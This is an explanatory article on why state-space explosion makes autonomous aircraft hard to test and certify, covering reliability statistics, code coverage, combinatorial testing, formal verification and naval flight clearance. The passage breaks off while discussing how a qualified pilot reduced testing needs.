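# State-space explosion in testing and certifying autonomous systems, and how human operators limited it

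## System states, testing and certification

State-space explosion is the exponential growth in the number of states a system can be in as its designers add inputs, components or time steps. It limits how much anyone can learn about a system by testing it. A light switch has two states, and an engineer can test both. An aircraft that flies itself has so many that a test programme can cover only a small fraction of them, so the certifying authority must decide whether to let it fly without a complete record of trials. Crewed aircraft and driven cars met the same weather and traffic, but their certification relied on a qualified person at the controls to deal with whatever the tests had left out. Autonomous systems take over some or all of that person's work, so testers and regulators need another source of confidence.

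### The basic terms

A *state* of an autonomous system is a complete description of it at one moment. For a small uncrewed aircraft that carries blood samples from a rural clinic to a hospital laboratory, the state consists of its sensor readings, the contents of its memory (a stored map, the last known position of a nearby helicopter), its mode (climbing, cruising, landing) and the relevant surroundings, such as wind, light and birds. If any one of these changes, the aircraft is in a different state. The *state space* is the set of all the states it could be in. Some testers use the term more narrowly. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for government test teams, uses it to mean the input conditions of a simulation.

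The *operating envelope* is the set of conditions in which an authority has approved the aircraft to operate, such as daylight, no icing and winds below ten metres a second. For road vehicles, engineers call it the operational design domain. An envelope shrinks the state space but still includes every combination of permitted wind, light and traffic, and sudden fog can put the aircraft outside it in mid-flight. An *off-nominal condition* is a failure or situation the designers did not expect, such as a motor losing power just as the satellite signal drops out. The *fallback* is the person or system that must take over when the main controller fails.

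*Test and evaluation* means running the aircraft under chosen conditions and judging the results against its intended purpose. *Verification* checks that the aircraft meets its specification, and *validation* checks that the specification meets the need. Suppose the specification for an aircraft carrying blood requires it to land within one metre of the centre of the pad but does not mention temperature. If the aircraft lands accurately but the blood has spoiled, it passes verification and fails validation. *Coverage* is the share of relevant conditions that the tests represent, whereas code coverage is the share of program code that the tests run. The Department of Defense cautions that high code coverage need not indicate adequate testing of the whole system. For example, tests in calm air could run every line of the landing software without showing how the aircraft handles gusts.

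*Certification* is an authority's formal decision that the evidence is sufficient for a stated use. Good test results alone do not certify a system. In the Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015-2018* (2015), a Pentagon working group explained that test results go to a certification board as a body of evidence, and a senior official then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

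That evidence can include more than trials. *Formal verification* proves mathematically that a stated property holds in every state of a model of the system. Engineers either prove the property as a theorem or use model checking, in which a program searches every possible run of the model for a violation. The proof applies only to the model, so someone must also show that the model resembles the aircraft. *Run-time assurance* does part of the checking during flight. A simpler, separately checked monitor overrides the complex controller before it breaks a safety limit, for instance by turning the aircraft back from the edge of an airport's airspace. An *assurance case* gathers all this into a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The working group likened it to a court case, where arguments have to connect the evidence to the claims.

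*Automation* is a machine carrying out predetermined responses in well-defined tasks. For example, an automated aircraft turns for home whenever its battery falls below 30 per cent. *Autonomy* is a machine choosing its own response, including in situations that nobody programmed in advance. An autonomous aircraft that finds an ambulance parked on its landing pad selects another place to land. The distinction depends on the task, not the technique. As the Department of Defense points out, an autonomous system can run entirely on complex hand-written rules, without any machine learning (software that derives its behaviour from data). Testers can list the triggers of an automatic rule, but to test autonomy they must judge responses that nobody wrote down.

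Three terms describe the human's part in this decision-making. A human *in the loop* makes each decision. For example, the aircraft proposes a landing place and waits for approval. A human *on the loop* supervises, perhaps watching a dozen aircraft, and can intervene. With the human *out of the loop*, the aircraft acts without human approval or supervision. One aircraft may pass through all three arrangements in a single flight, so testers also have to examine the transitions between them, including the case in which the design relies on a human to intervene and no one does.

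### Counting the combinations

Suppose twenty factors affect a delivery flight, among them wind speed, temperature, visibility, sun angle, battery charge and the weight of the load. Suppose also that the testers settle for four levels of each, so that the wind is calm, light, moderate or strong. One factor gives four conditions, two give 4 × 4 = 16, three give 64, and twenty give

4²⁰ = 1,099,511,627,776

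or about 1.1 trillion. At one run a second, day and night, the tests take roughly 35,000 years. A twenty-first factor, such as the presence of birds, multiplies everything by four and brings the total to about 139,000 years. Finer measurement is dearer still. With eight levels of each of the twenty factors in place of four, the count grows by 2²⁰, a little over a million times.

Faster testing has limited benefit because each added factor multiplies the number of flights to test. A computing cluster that simulates a million flights a second would finish the original 1.1 trillion in under two weeks, and the Department of Defense describes simulation over trillions of scenarios as a practical method. Adding ten more factors at four levels each would increase the time to more than 36,000 years. Simulation on that scale also requires simplifying assumptions, which reduce accuracy.

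Most of these combinations do not matter. Some cannot occur, such as snow at thirty degrees Celsius, and many others make no difference to the flight, which is why engineers have always managed with far fewer tests than there are combinations. But someone has to know beforehand which combinations are safe to skip. For a wing, engineers have a physical model, so they can measure the lift at two nearby speeds and calculate it for the speeds between. The Department of Defense warns that components built by machine learning may have no such model. Without one, only tests of the whole system can show how they behave.

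The Pentagon's guidebook gives some idea of how many factors can vary. It lists ten for weather: temperature, pressure, humidity, cloud, precipitation, illumination, winds, currents, sun angles and visibility. It lists eight for terrain: vegetation, structures, elevation, obstacles, surface composition and hardness, snow and ice, colours, and heat absorption or loss. Another seven come under background and clutter: vehicles, pedestrians, wildlife, bystanders, intruders, non-participating friendly forces and radio traffic. Adversaries and teammates are further groups, each with an open-ended number of factors. All of these can occur in different quantities, at different distances and with different timing.

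The Department of Defense estimates the total at billions to trillions of combinations but gives no calculation. The estimate looks low, because the twenty-five factors under weather, terrain and background produce about 34 million combinations at two levels each, 847 billion at three, and more than a quadrillion at four, without counting adversaries or teammates.

Counting the possible inputs to the software gives a much larger number. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) uses the example of a small colour image of 256 by 256 pixels. Each of the 65,536 pixels can show any of 16,777,216 colours (256 levels each of red, green and blue), so the number of possible images is 16,777,216 to the power of 65,536. That number has more than 473,000 digits, compared with thirteen for the number of combinations in the twenty-factor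 example.

Nearly all of those images are coloured noise that no camera will ever record, so the figure greatly overstates the range of scenes a tester must consider. It still exposes an assumption in the smaller counts. A tester who writes down "dusk, light rain, ambulance on the pad" as one condition assumes that the software treats a vast number of different images as equivalent. The guidebook's example of a failure is a road vehicle whose vision component stops for a certain shade of red, whatever the shape of the object. A test plan with two levels, stop sign present and stop sign absent, could miss this fault unless something else of that shade happened to be in view.

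### Adding time

Each test so far has covered a single moment, but many systems have memory, so what they do now depends on what happened earlier. If the delivery aircraft lost its satellite signal a minute ago, it may be steering by an outdated estimate of its position, even though the air around it is the same as on any other flight. The definition of a state already includes memory, but testers can seldom set a complex memory directly to every value it might hold. They have to produce those values by putting the aircraft through a sequence of events, so they have to test sequences.

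If a system can meet any of N conditions at each moment, it can meet Nᵗ sequences over t moments. A single factor with four levels, observed at twenty moments, produces 4²⁰ histories, the same 1.1 trillion as twenty factors at one moment. Twenty factors over two moments produce 1.1 trillion squared, or about 1.2 trillion trillion. The true number is smaller because some changes are unlikely, such as a calm turning into a gale within a second, but it still grows exponentially as long as each moment has more than one possible continuation. With only two continuations per step, one starting point leads to more than a million trillion histories after sixty steps.

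Software that keeps learning in service adds to the problem because it changes somewhat after it passes its tests. The Department of Defense describes test results for such a system as a snapshot of its performance. Many systems avoid this problem. Ellis and colleagues note that when engineers freeze a learned component before testing, it can count as deterministic, giving the same output for the same input, although its input space is as large as before.

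### How the term entered defence testing

American defence planners took up the problem in earnest with the US Air Force's *Technology Horizons* (2010), a study led by its chief scientist, Werner Dahm, of the technologies the service should pursue over the following two decades. Its main finding was that the Air Force stood to gain most from far greater use of autonomous systems. Its main reservation concerned "near-infinite state systems", which could receive so many possible inputs that testers could try only an insignificant fraction of them. According to the study, engineers could already build highly autonomous machines, but with existing methods they could certify them only for comparatively trivial uses. Dahm's team also feared that adversaries would gain an advantage by skipping certification.

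In an interview for Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Over the Horizons* (2011), Dahm said that testing each possibility by brute force was "out of the question". The difficulty of testing, he said, rose exponentially as systems took in more sensor data and had more possible responses. He proposed designing software from the outset to test itself, and redefining what counts as an adequately verified system. He thought the task would become much more manageable if the Air Force accepted a tiny amount of risk. That is a sensible trade, but the certifying authority would still need some way to show that the risk in the untested part is tiny.

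In April 2011 the Secretary of Defense made autonomy one of seven priorities for science and technology spending. In July 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, called for new test techniques for the particular difficulties of autonomy. The board also said, in a passage the Department of Defense later quoted, that the autonomous technologies then in the field had bypassed formal testing because of the urgent demands of recent wars. As a result, testers had little experience of certifying such systems at the end of development.

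In the 2013 fiscal year, an Air Force Research Laboratory group working on the testing of autonomy and a Pentagon-wide working group held several workshops to identify the lasting difficulties. The Department of Defense published the results in its May 2015 strategy, which puts "State-Space Explosion" first in its list of challenges. The working group gave two reasons why nobody can exhaustively search the space of an autonomous system's decisions. The system may be non-deterministic, so that one input can lead to several different outputs and a single successful run is weak evidence. Or it may be deterministic but intractably complex, because the space grows exponentially with every added condition, factor and interaction. As a result, testers had no established measure of success. A team could report ten thousand safe flights but could not say how much of the space they represented, because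 it had no usable total for comparison.

The term "state-space explosion" remained in use in the technical literature, and Ellis and colleagues took it from the 2015 strategy. The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook covers the same problem under the heading of test adequacy and coverage.

### Reactive surroundings and emergent behaviour

The next two challenges in the 2015 strategy look like separate problems, but both bear on the size of the space.

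The second source of new states is an unpredictable environment. Designers want autonomy so that a machine can work in conditions nobody has tried, so the list of factors has no natural end. The Department of Defense's working group was particularly concerned about environments that contain other decision-makers. A hill doesn't react to the delivery aircraft, but a helicopter pilot who sees the aircraft turn may turn as well. The aircraft then responds, and each response opens new possibilities. If the pilot and the aircraft each have three options (hold course, climb or turn), one exchange has nine possible outcomes. Five exchanges have 59,049, and ten have about 3.5 billion, all from a single starting position in unchanging weather. A tester who scripts the helicopter's path in advance covers only one of these sequences.

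The third challenge is emergent behaviour, meaning patterns in a whole system that are hard or impossible to predict from the behaviour of its parts. For example, two delivery aircraft approaching the same pad might each follow a sensible rule to give way to the other. Both would hover until their batteries ran down, although a test of either aircraft alone would reveal no fault.

Engineers usually limit the number of tests a large system needs by testing its parts separately, but emergence undermines this approach. If a navigation unit, an obstacle-avoidance unit and a third unit have 1,000 states each, testing them separately takes 3,000 runs. Testing them together takes a billion if any combination of their states may produce something new. Most units do not interact so thoroughly, and good design limits the ways in which they can. Still, the working group observed that small and apparently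 insignificant factors can combine to produce emergent behaviour, so testers cannot safely ignore factors that look unimportant. The Department of Defense still recommends starting with components and building up from there, but warns that even tests of the assembled system may not reveal every emergent behaviour.

### The human share of the work

The older machines had enormous state spaces too, which complicates this history. The 2015 strategy is inconsistent about whether their software was tested exhaustively. In one place, the Department of Defense's working group described testing all possible states as standard practice, which autonomy was now putting out of reach. Further on, it called the belief that existing software had been exhaustively tested a misguided assumption. The later statement is surely correct, given how quickly the combinations multiply. Software in crewed aircraft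 went through checklists, reviews and selected tests, which raised confidence in it without covering every state. Authorities still certified those aircraft, with a human operator to handle what the machine could not.

The car industry formalizes this reliance on a person in ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund et al., 2018) explains that engineers rate each hazard on the probability of exposure to it, the severity of the possible harm, and the driver's ability to control the situation. The combined rating determines how rigorous development and verification must be. A capable driver can therefore reduce the evidence a manufacturer must produce for a given function. If there is no driver, the controllability rating needs a new basis.

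According to the Department of Defense, the human in a traditional system observes the conditions and adjusts the machine to reach the objective safely. An autonomous system has to do both itself, and testers have to evaluate how well it does them across all the varying conditions. This account is accurate but broad, since "observes and adjusts" could describe a pilot correcting for a crosswind, a pilot who disbelieves a faulty instrument, or an operator who calls off a mission because something looks wrong. A replacement for one of these skills may be no use for the others, so each case has to start by identifying what the human did that testing did not have to do.

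## Why neither sampling nor proof covers all the states

Authorities have certified crewed aircraft without testing their software exhaustively, so the size of the state space cannot be the only reason autonomous aircraft are hard to certify. The difficulty also depends on how established methods work with so few tests, and whether their assumptions still hold when the software chooses what to do.

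### Covering the code

Aviation authorities judge airborne software against DO-178C, which the American industry body RTCA issued in 2011 to replace DO-178B. The standard grades software by the harm a failure could do, and Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Developers write tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the program they run. At Level A, the tests must achieve *modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC.

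*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains the reasoning behind the same rule in DO-178B. Statistical quality control works well for physical devices but not for software, and nobody has found an objective measure of software quality to replace it. Any conclusion about quality is risky unless the tests cover every possible input. Authorities therefore rely partly on code coverage to judge whether the testing is complete.

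MC/DC applies where a program makes a yes-or-no decision from several conditions. Suppose the aircraft carrying blood samples unlocks its cargo box only if it is on the ground, its rotors have stopped and it has received the hospital's code. Three conditions have 2³ = 8 combinations, but MC/DC requires only enough tests to show that each condition can change the outcome while the others stay the same. Four tests are enough. In one, all three conditions are true and the box unlocks. In each of the other three, a different condition is false and the box stays locked. In general, n conditions need at least n + 1 tests, compared with 2ⁿ to cover every combination. For twenty conditions, the minimum is 21 tests instead of 1,048,576.

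The method reduces the number of tests needed for the program's logic, but not the number of situations the aircraft may meet. All four tests would pass even if the ground sensor mistook long grass for the ground and the box opened in the air. If the designers never thought of a child reaching for the box, the program would have no code to handle it, and a coverage measurement would not reveal the omission because it includes only code that exists.

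Code can also run correctly many times and then fail on a new value. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost after its software failed to convert a number from one format to another. The conversion failed because Ariane 5 had a higher horizontal velocity than the earlier Ariane 4, so a test at Ariane 4 speeds would have run the faulty line and passed.

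Code coverage is even less informative for a neural network, a learned program that passes its input through layers of multiplication and addition. The network performs nearly the same operations on every image, so testing it on a single photograph of an empty landing pad can run almost all of its code. A fault like the blindness to one shade of red lies in the numbers the network has learned, so code coverage cannot detect it.

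### Counting failure-free hours

Testers can instead ignore the code, fly the aircraft under realistic conditions and count failures. Suppose each flight has the same chance p of failing, whatever happened on the others. The chance that n flights in a row all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A clean record does not show that p is zero, because a slightly unreliable aircraft could be lucky. The testers can, however, find the largest p that would still produce a clean record 5 per cent of the time:

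(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n test flights without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 flights without a failure, testers can claim a rate below about 1 in 100, and after 10,000, a rate below about 3 in 10,000.

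Civil aviation requires much lower failure rates. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation, which they note excludes software faults. They consider the requirement reasonable. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over thirty years, a system that just met it would still have about a one in ten chance of causing at least one such failure, and an airliner has many critical systems.

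If testers count each hour as a trial, they need about 3 billion hours without a failure to show a rate of one failure per billion hours. That would take one aircraft 342,000 years, or a thousand aircraft flying day and night 342 years. The same calculation applies to the miles a driverless car must cover. One failure raises the total to about 4.7 billion hours. If engineers then change the software to fix the fault, the earlier hours were logged on a slightly different product.

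Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA by a different calculation. They calculated how long testers would wait, on average, for one failure in a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy would take over 1.1 million years. Testing ten copies at once would take about 114,000 years, and testing ten thousand would take 114 years, but budgets for such expensive systems rarely allow more than ten.

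Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after programmers removed the first bug to under 0.1 per cent after they removed the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that the program would reach the required reliability once programmers had removed 23 bugs. But each remaining bug took longer to appear as the program improved, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. The figures for the experiment's six programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

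The other is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 100 million. If the failures are not independent, that chance could be as high as one in a hundred.

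Experiments suggest that separately written versions of a program do not fail independently. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini's explanation is that some inputs are harder than others, so programmers who work separately still tend to get the same ones wrong. Testing cannot show whether versions fail independently at the low failure rates that matter. If shared failures occurred once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal none.

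Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer should believe after watching a system work perfectly. They used Bayesian statistics, which combines a prior belief with new evidence. An observer who starts with no information and sees t₀ hours without a failure should give the system a probability of

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of surviving another t hours. Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half. A thousand perfect hours therefore justify an even bet on another thousand. For an even chance of surviving a billion hours, the observer must first watch a billion.

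A strong prior belief would reduce the testing time needed, but it needs its own justification. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, must already believe in roughly that figure before testing begins. A good record with similar products gives limited help. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an observer with no other information should expect it to succeed next time with probability 11/12, which leaves a 1/12 chance that the new system misses its target.

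Computing has since become much cheaper. By the rule of three, a trillion simulated hours without failure would support a claim of at most 3 failures per trillion hours. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that fast simulation had eased the shortage of test hours. The main doubts are then whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that marks each run as a pass or a failure is right. They also rejected the fixed numerical limits that other writers had attributed to them, because how much reliability anyone can show depends on the system and the evidence. Some nuclear protection systems, for example, could in principle consist of only a few lines of code.

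### Testing combinations of factors

Engineers rarely draw test conditions at random. In a *designed experiment*, they choose a small set that lets them separate the effects of several factors. Suppose wind, light and load each have two levels. Testing every combination on the delivery aircraft takes eight flights, but the four below include every pair of levels for any two factors. The landing errors are invented for illustration.

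| Wind | Light | Load | Landing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Day | Empty | 20 cm |
| Calm | Night | Full | 30 cm |
| Strong | Day | Full | 60 cm |
| Strong | Night | Empty | 70 cm |

The two flights in strong wind average 65 centimetres and the two in calm air average 25, so the estimated effect of strong wind is 40 centimetres. Light and load do not distort this estimate as long as each adds a fixed amount regardless of the other conditions. If darkness matters only when the aircraft is full, the estimate for wind wrongly includes part of that joint effect. Engineers can separate the wind effect from the joint effect by flying more of the eight combinations.

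*Combinatorial testing* uses similar tables to find faults. Pairwise testing includes every pair of values from different factors at least once, and t-way testing does the same for every combination of t values. The method is efficient because one test of twenty factors covers 190 pairs. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a device with twenty inputs of ten values each, which has 10²⁰ combinations. One tool covers all the pairs in 180 tests, and about 20,000 tests would cover every combination of four values. By their rule of thumb, fewer than a thousand tests would cover every four-way combination for the delivery aircraft, which has 1.1 trillion combinations in all.

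The four flights in the table omit strong wind at night with a full load, so pairwise testing misses any fault that appears only when all three conditions occur together. The method therefore assumes that a few factors are enough to trigger any failure. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a medical device that failed when the altitude adjustment was at zero metres and the flow rate was below 2.2 litres a minute. Pairwise testing would have caught this fault because only two factors triggered it.

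Good evidence supports the assumption for conventional software. Kuhn and colleagues drew on a review of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices, 109 of which had enough detail to identify the trigger. Pairwise testing could have detected 97 per cent of those faults, and the most complex needed four conditions. In early versions of a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 per cent of failures, and none needed more than six. The group's own study of 329 error reports from a large NASA data system also found no failure that needed more than six. If no fault in a system needs more than six factors, testing every six-way combination is effectively exhaustive, provided each factor has only a few distinct values.

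Kuhn and colleagues caution that most real inputs are continuous, so testers must divide them into classes and assume that the software treats every value in a class alike. They add that the method may work less well for real-time software, where failures can depend on the order of events. Their records are also limited to failures that somebody found. A failure that required ten factors to combine would seldom occur in service, so it would seldom be recorded.

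The closest case to an autonomous system in their review is Remote Agent, NASA software that planned and carried out spacecraft operations without human intervention. Pairwise tests found more than 80 per cent of the bugs in two categories of planning fault, but only about half of those in the software's engine and interfaces.

### Unknown proportions and sudden changes

Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) argue in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* that neither random sampling nor designed experiments can deal with advanced autonomy. They wrote the paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government.

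Their objection to sampling is that the rule of three holds only if the test conditions occur as often as they will in service, and for an autonomous system nobody is likely to know how often that is. Suppose the delivery aircraft fails on one foggy flight in a hundred and never in clear air. If 1 per cent of test flights encounter fog, the aircraft has a 74 per cent chance of completing 3,000 flights without a failure. The testers would then use the rule to claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. But if the hospital's valley has fog on one day in five, the true rate there is 1 in 500. More test flights with the same share of fog would tighten the bound without making it any more relevant to the valley.

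This example is easy to correct because fog is an obvious factor and weather services record it. For a learned vision component, the relevant factor might be a shade of red or an angle of reflected light that nobody has thought to measure. An adversary who looks for conditions in which the system performs poorly and then creates them makes the proportions even harder to predict, but Sparrow and colleagues maintain that the proportions would be unknown even without an adversary.

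The objection to designed experiments is that the system's response is too complex and nonlinear to interpolate between tested conditions. An engineer who measures landing error in winds of four and eight metres a second usually expects an intermediate error at six. But a program that chooses among routes may switch from one to another at 6.1 metres a second and fly into a different set of hazards. Littlewood and Strigini had similarly argued that software in general fails because of particular, non-obvious combinations of events, whereas a mechanical part usually fails because some identifiable stress is too high.

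Sparrow and colleagues do not apply this argument to every automatic function. Anti-lock brakes respond to a simple threshold on a well-understood sensor, and existing methods test them adequately. Testing becomes difficult when software combines many inputs, maintains its own model of the world and generates options instead of picking from a list. With this limit, their argument is consistent with the findings of Kuhn and colleagues, most of whose evidence comes from conventional software. Whether failures of learned software also come from six factors or fewer is a separate empirical question, and it is unclear what counts as a factor when the input is an image.

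### Searching for failures

If testers cannot cover the state space evenly, they can concentrate on the parts where something goes wrong. Sparrow and colleagues thought efficient search would be a key part of solving the problem, but warned that it might not be enough.

Engineers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool to look for *performance boundaries*, places where a small change in conditions causes a large change in the result. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated undersea vehicle that must reach a goal and then a recovery point before its battery runs out. Three square obstacles, each 400 metres across, lie in the way. Each has an east-west and a north-south position, so the search has six dimensions. Moving one obstacle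 slightly can close a channel and turn a successful mission into a failure.

The tool runs some simulations and fits a statistical model to the results. For any untried arrangement of obstacles, the model predicts a score and estimates the uncertainty. The tool then picks new arrangements where the score seems to change steeply or the uncertainty is high, runs them and updates the model. Afterwards it groups the results by type and selects pairs of neighbouring arrangements with different outcomes. Test teams can use those pairs to choose the few trials they run at sea. *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018) reports that the tool helped to plan trials with a real vehicle at the Keyport naval test facility.

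Mullins and colleagues tested their search on mathematical functions with known boundaries. It found nearly all of a boundary with fewer than half the runs that an evenly spread sample needed. But the number of runs rose greatly from two dimensions to three, and they acknowledge that it still grows exponentially. Adding one factor with two levels doubles the number of combinations, which cancels the saving from halving the runs.

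Random variation weakens the search further. In *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019) added ocean currents and navigation drift to the simulation, then ran 40,000 scenarios ten times each. In three runs of the same scenario, the vehicle succeeded completely once, stayed safe but missed its objective once, and reached its objective but broke a safety rule once. The boundary had become a band in which outcomes were uncertain. In simplified models with the same kind of noise, the search lost its advantage over the method it was meant to improve on as the band widened, and eventually spread its samples just as evenly.

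*Adaptive stress testing* searches for sequences of events that cause failures. A learning program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as gusts, sensor errors and the moves of other aircraft, and chooses a new set at each step. It is rewarded for causing a failure and penalized for using improbable disturbances, so over many runs it learns to find the most likely ways for the aircraft to fail. This suits systems with memory, because a failure may need ten ordinary events in a particular order. The designers get a list of faults to fix, but if the search finds none, it may simply have missed them.

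Neither kind of search gives a failure rate. To estimate one, engineers use *rare-event simulation*, which makes dangerous conditions common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a violent gust occurs on one flight in a million. Engineers simulate 1,000 flights, put the gust in 500 of them and see 100 failures, all in gusts. One in five gusty flights therefore fails, and multiplying that by the one in a million chance of a gust gives a failure rate of 2 in 10 million. With ordinary sampling, engineers would have to simulate about 5 million flights to see one such failure.

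The saving depends entirely on the one-in-a-million figure being right. If gusts are ten times as common as the engineers believe, so are the failures. The calculation also covers only the dangers that the engineers or the search program made more frequent in the simulation. Rare-event simulation greatly reduces the number of runs, but it still needs the probabilities that Sparrow and colleagues think will be unknown.

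### Proving properties of a model

Formal verification avoids sampling. An engineer can apply it to the two delivery aircraft that each give way to the other until their batteries run down. Modelling each aircraft as approaching, waiting, landing or parked gives 4 × 4 = 16 combined states. A model-checking program starts with both aircraft approaching and follows every move the rules permit. It soon reaches the state in which both are waiting and neither may move. If the engineer adds a rule that the aircraft with the lower registration number lands first, the program can confirm that no sequence of moves leads to a standstill.

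Model checking provides stronger evidence than any number of successful flights, because it covers every state in the model. It is particularly good at finding faults that depend on rare timing, such as those caused by the interleaving of parallel tasks in Remote Agent. But it faces the same exponential growth as testing. Twenty aircraft with four stages each have 1.1 trillion combined states. Engineers can merge equivalent states and prove some properties without listing every state, which lets them check much larger systems when the design is well structured.

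A proof is also limited by what its model leaves out. The proof about registration numbers assumes that each aircraft receives the other's number. If a radio fails, both aircraft may wait or both may land, even though the proof is still valid for its model. An engineer can add radio failure to the model and repeat the proof, but must first think of it. Littlewood and Strigini regard this gap between the formal description and the real product as more fundamental than mistakes in the proof, which better techniques can reduce. A bridge designer covers such gaps by making the bridge stronger than the calculation requires, but software has no comparable quantity to increase.

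For some systems, engineers lack what they need to begin a proof. Mullins and colleagues point out that model checking needs a complete model of the decision-making software, and test engineers often cannot see inside a proprietary product. With a vision component, engineers cannot fully state the property to prove, because nobody has a formal definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels. They instead prove narrower statements, for example that slightly brightening one particular image does not change the component's answer.

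In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, though they knew of no such problem then. By 2011 they saw that the tools had improved and that engineers had become more experienced with them. But they complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. Without that record, it is hard to judge how much confidence a proof should add.

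Proof is most practical for small software, which is one reason run-time assurance uses simple monitors. For the rest of the system, Sparrow and colleagues recommend an assurance case. They cite the precedent of weapons with explosive components, which the military fields after analysis has put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million or one in ten million, rates too low to confirm by testing. They also want instruments inside the decision-making software, so that testers can tell whether an error came from a misread sensor, bad reasoning or a poor choice among sound options. Littlewood and Strigini are more cautious about combining evidence. They find that a good development record followed by a long failure-free test justifies more confidence than either alone, though not dramatically more.

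Sparrow and colleagues add that testers of autonomous systems will have to check explicitly for failures that human training and common sense used to prevent. Replacing human operators also creates a risk that a whole fleet will fail at once. Machines with the same design and training are likely to share the same faults, whereas pilots with the same training still differ in how they read a situation.

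## Naval aircraft cleared for a qualified pilot

The US Navy clears aircraft and qualifies pilots through separate processes, and the engineers who clear an aircraft assume that a qualified pilot will fly it. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* (Costello, 2020) examines both processes to find out what could replace the pilot. Costello was a serving naval officer with access to the officials who run them, and most of his work concerns one task, landing a large helicopter at an unprepared site.

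### The flight clearance

Naval Air Systems Command must grant a *flight clearance* before naval personnel may operate a new aircraft, weapon or piece of software. *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification* (Costello, Jewell and Xu, 2021) summarizes the process in six steps. Officials set out what the mission requires and award a contract. The contractor checks the software against the contract and runs simulations to reduce the risk of flying it. Two rounds of flight tests follow.

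In *developmental testing*, trained test pilots check the aircraft against its contract. A typical requirement, judged pass or fail, is to reach 300 knots in level flight at 10,000 feet. In *operational testing*, ordinary fleet crews attempt the mission in realistic conditions, such as joining several other aircraft in a strike on a defended target. The testers then judge, largely subjectively, whether the aircraft suits its mission. An aircraft that passes the developmental tests can still fail the operational ones.

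Technical experts, each covering one field, review the evidence, which may be a set of flight data, an engineering analysis or a specialist's opinion (Costello and Xu, *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*, 2021). Costello's discussions with naval officials produced a list of eight reviewers, in fields such as software, flight controls and human-machine interaction, for a helicopter that picks its own landing site. Certification officials combine the reviews into one clearance for the whole aircraft. They certify that a qualified pilot can use the aircraft to carry out its mission safely, but the clearance does not cover flight without a qualified pilot.

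A different authority, the squadron's commanding officer, decides which pilots are qualified. A naval pilot who wants to become a helicopter aircraft commander, responsible for the aircraft and its crew, first qualifies as a second pilot. The candidate must then have at least 500 flight hours, including 150 in helicopters, complete a syllabus and pass an oral examination. Training to land at unprepared sites takes 17 events and 36 flight hours. Costello calls the procedure "largely a trust process" because the commanding officer must ultimately decide whether to trust the pilot's judgement when a flight does not go as planned. One commanding officer asks candidates about a one-way mission with no guarantee of a safe recovery, a problem with no right answer.

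### How the pilot reduced the testing

Costello links this arrangement to state-space explosion. He writes that testers checked a limited number of conditions because they believed a pilot or operator could use the available information to make a proper decision. This limited the state space they had to verify. His explanation combines at least four effects, some better supported than others.

The pilot keeps the aircraft inside its operating envelope. A UH-1, a common military transport helicopter, can land on a slope of up to six degrees, and some helicopters can tolerate a crosswind of only 5 to 10 knots at touchdown. According to Costello and Xu, the aircraft commander has to judge the slope and wind from about 200 feet, keep checking them on the way down and abandon the landing if either becomes unsafe. They do not say how much testing this saves, but testers can presumably concentrate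 on conditions up to the limits, because someone on board is responsible for staying within them.

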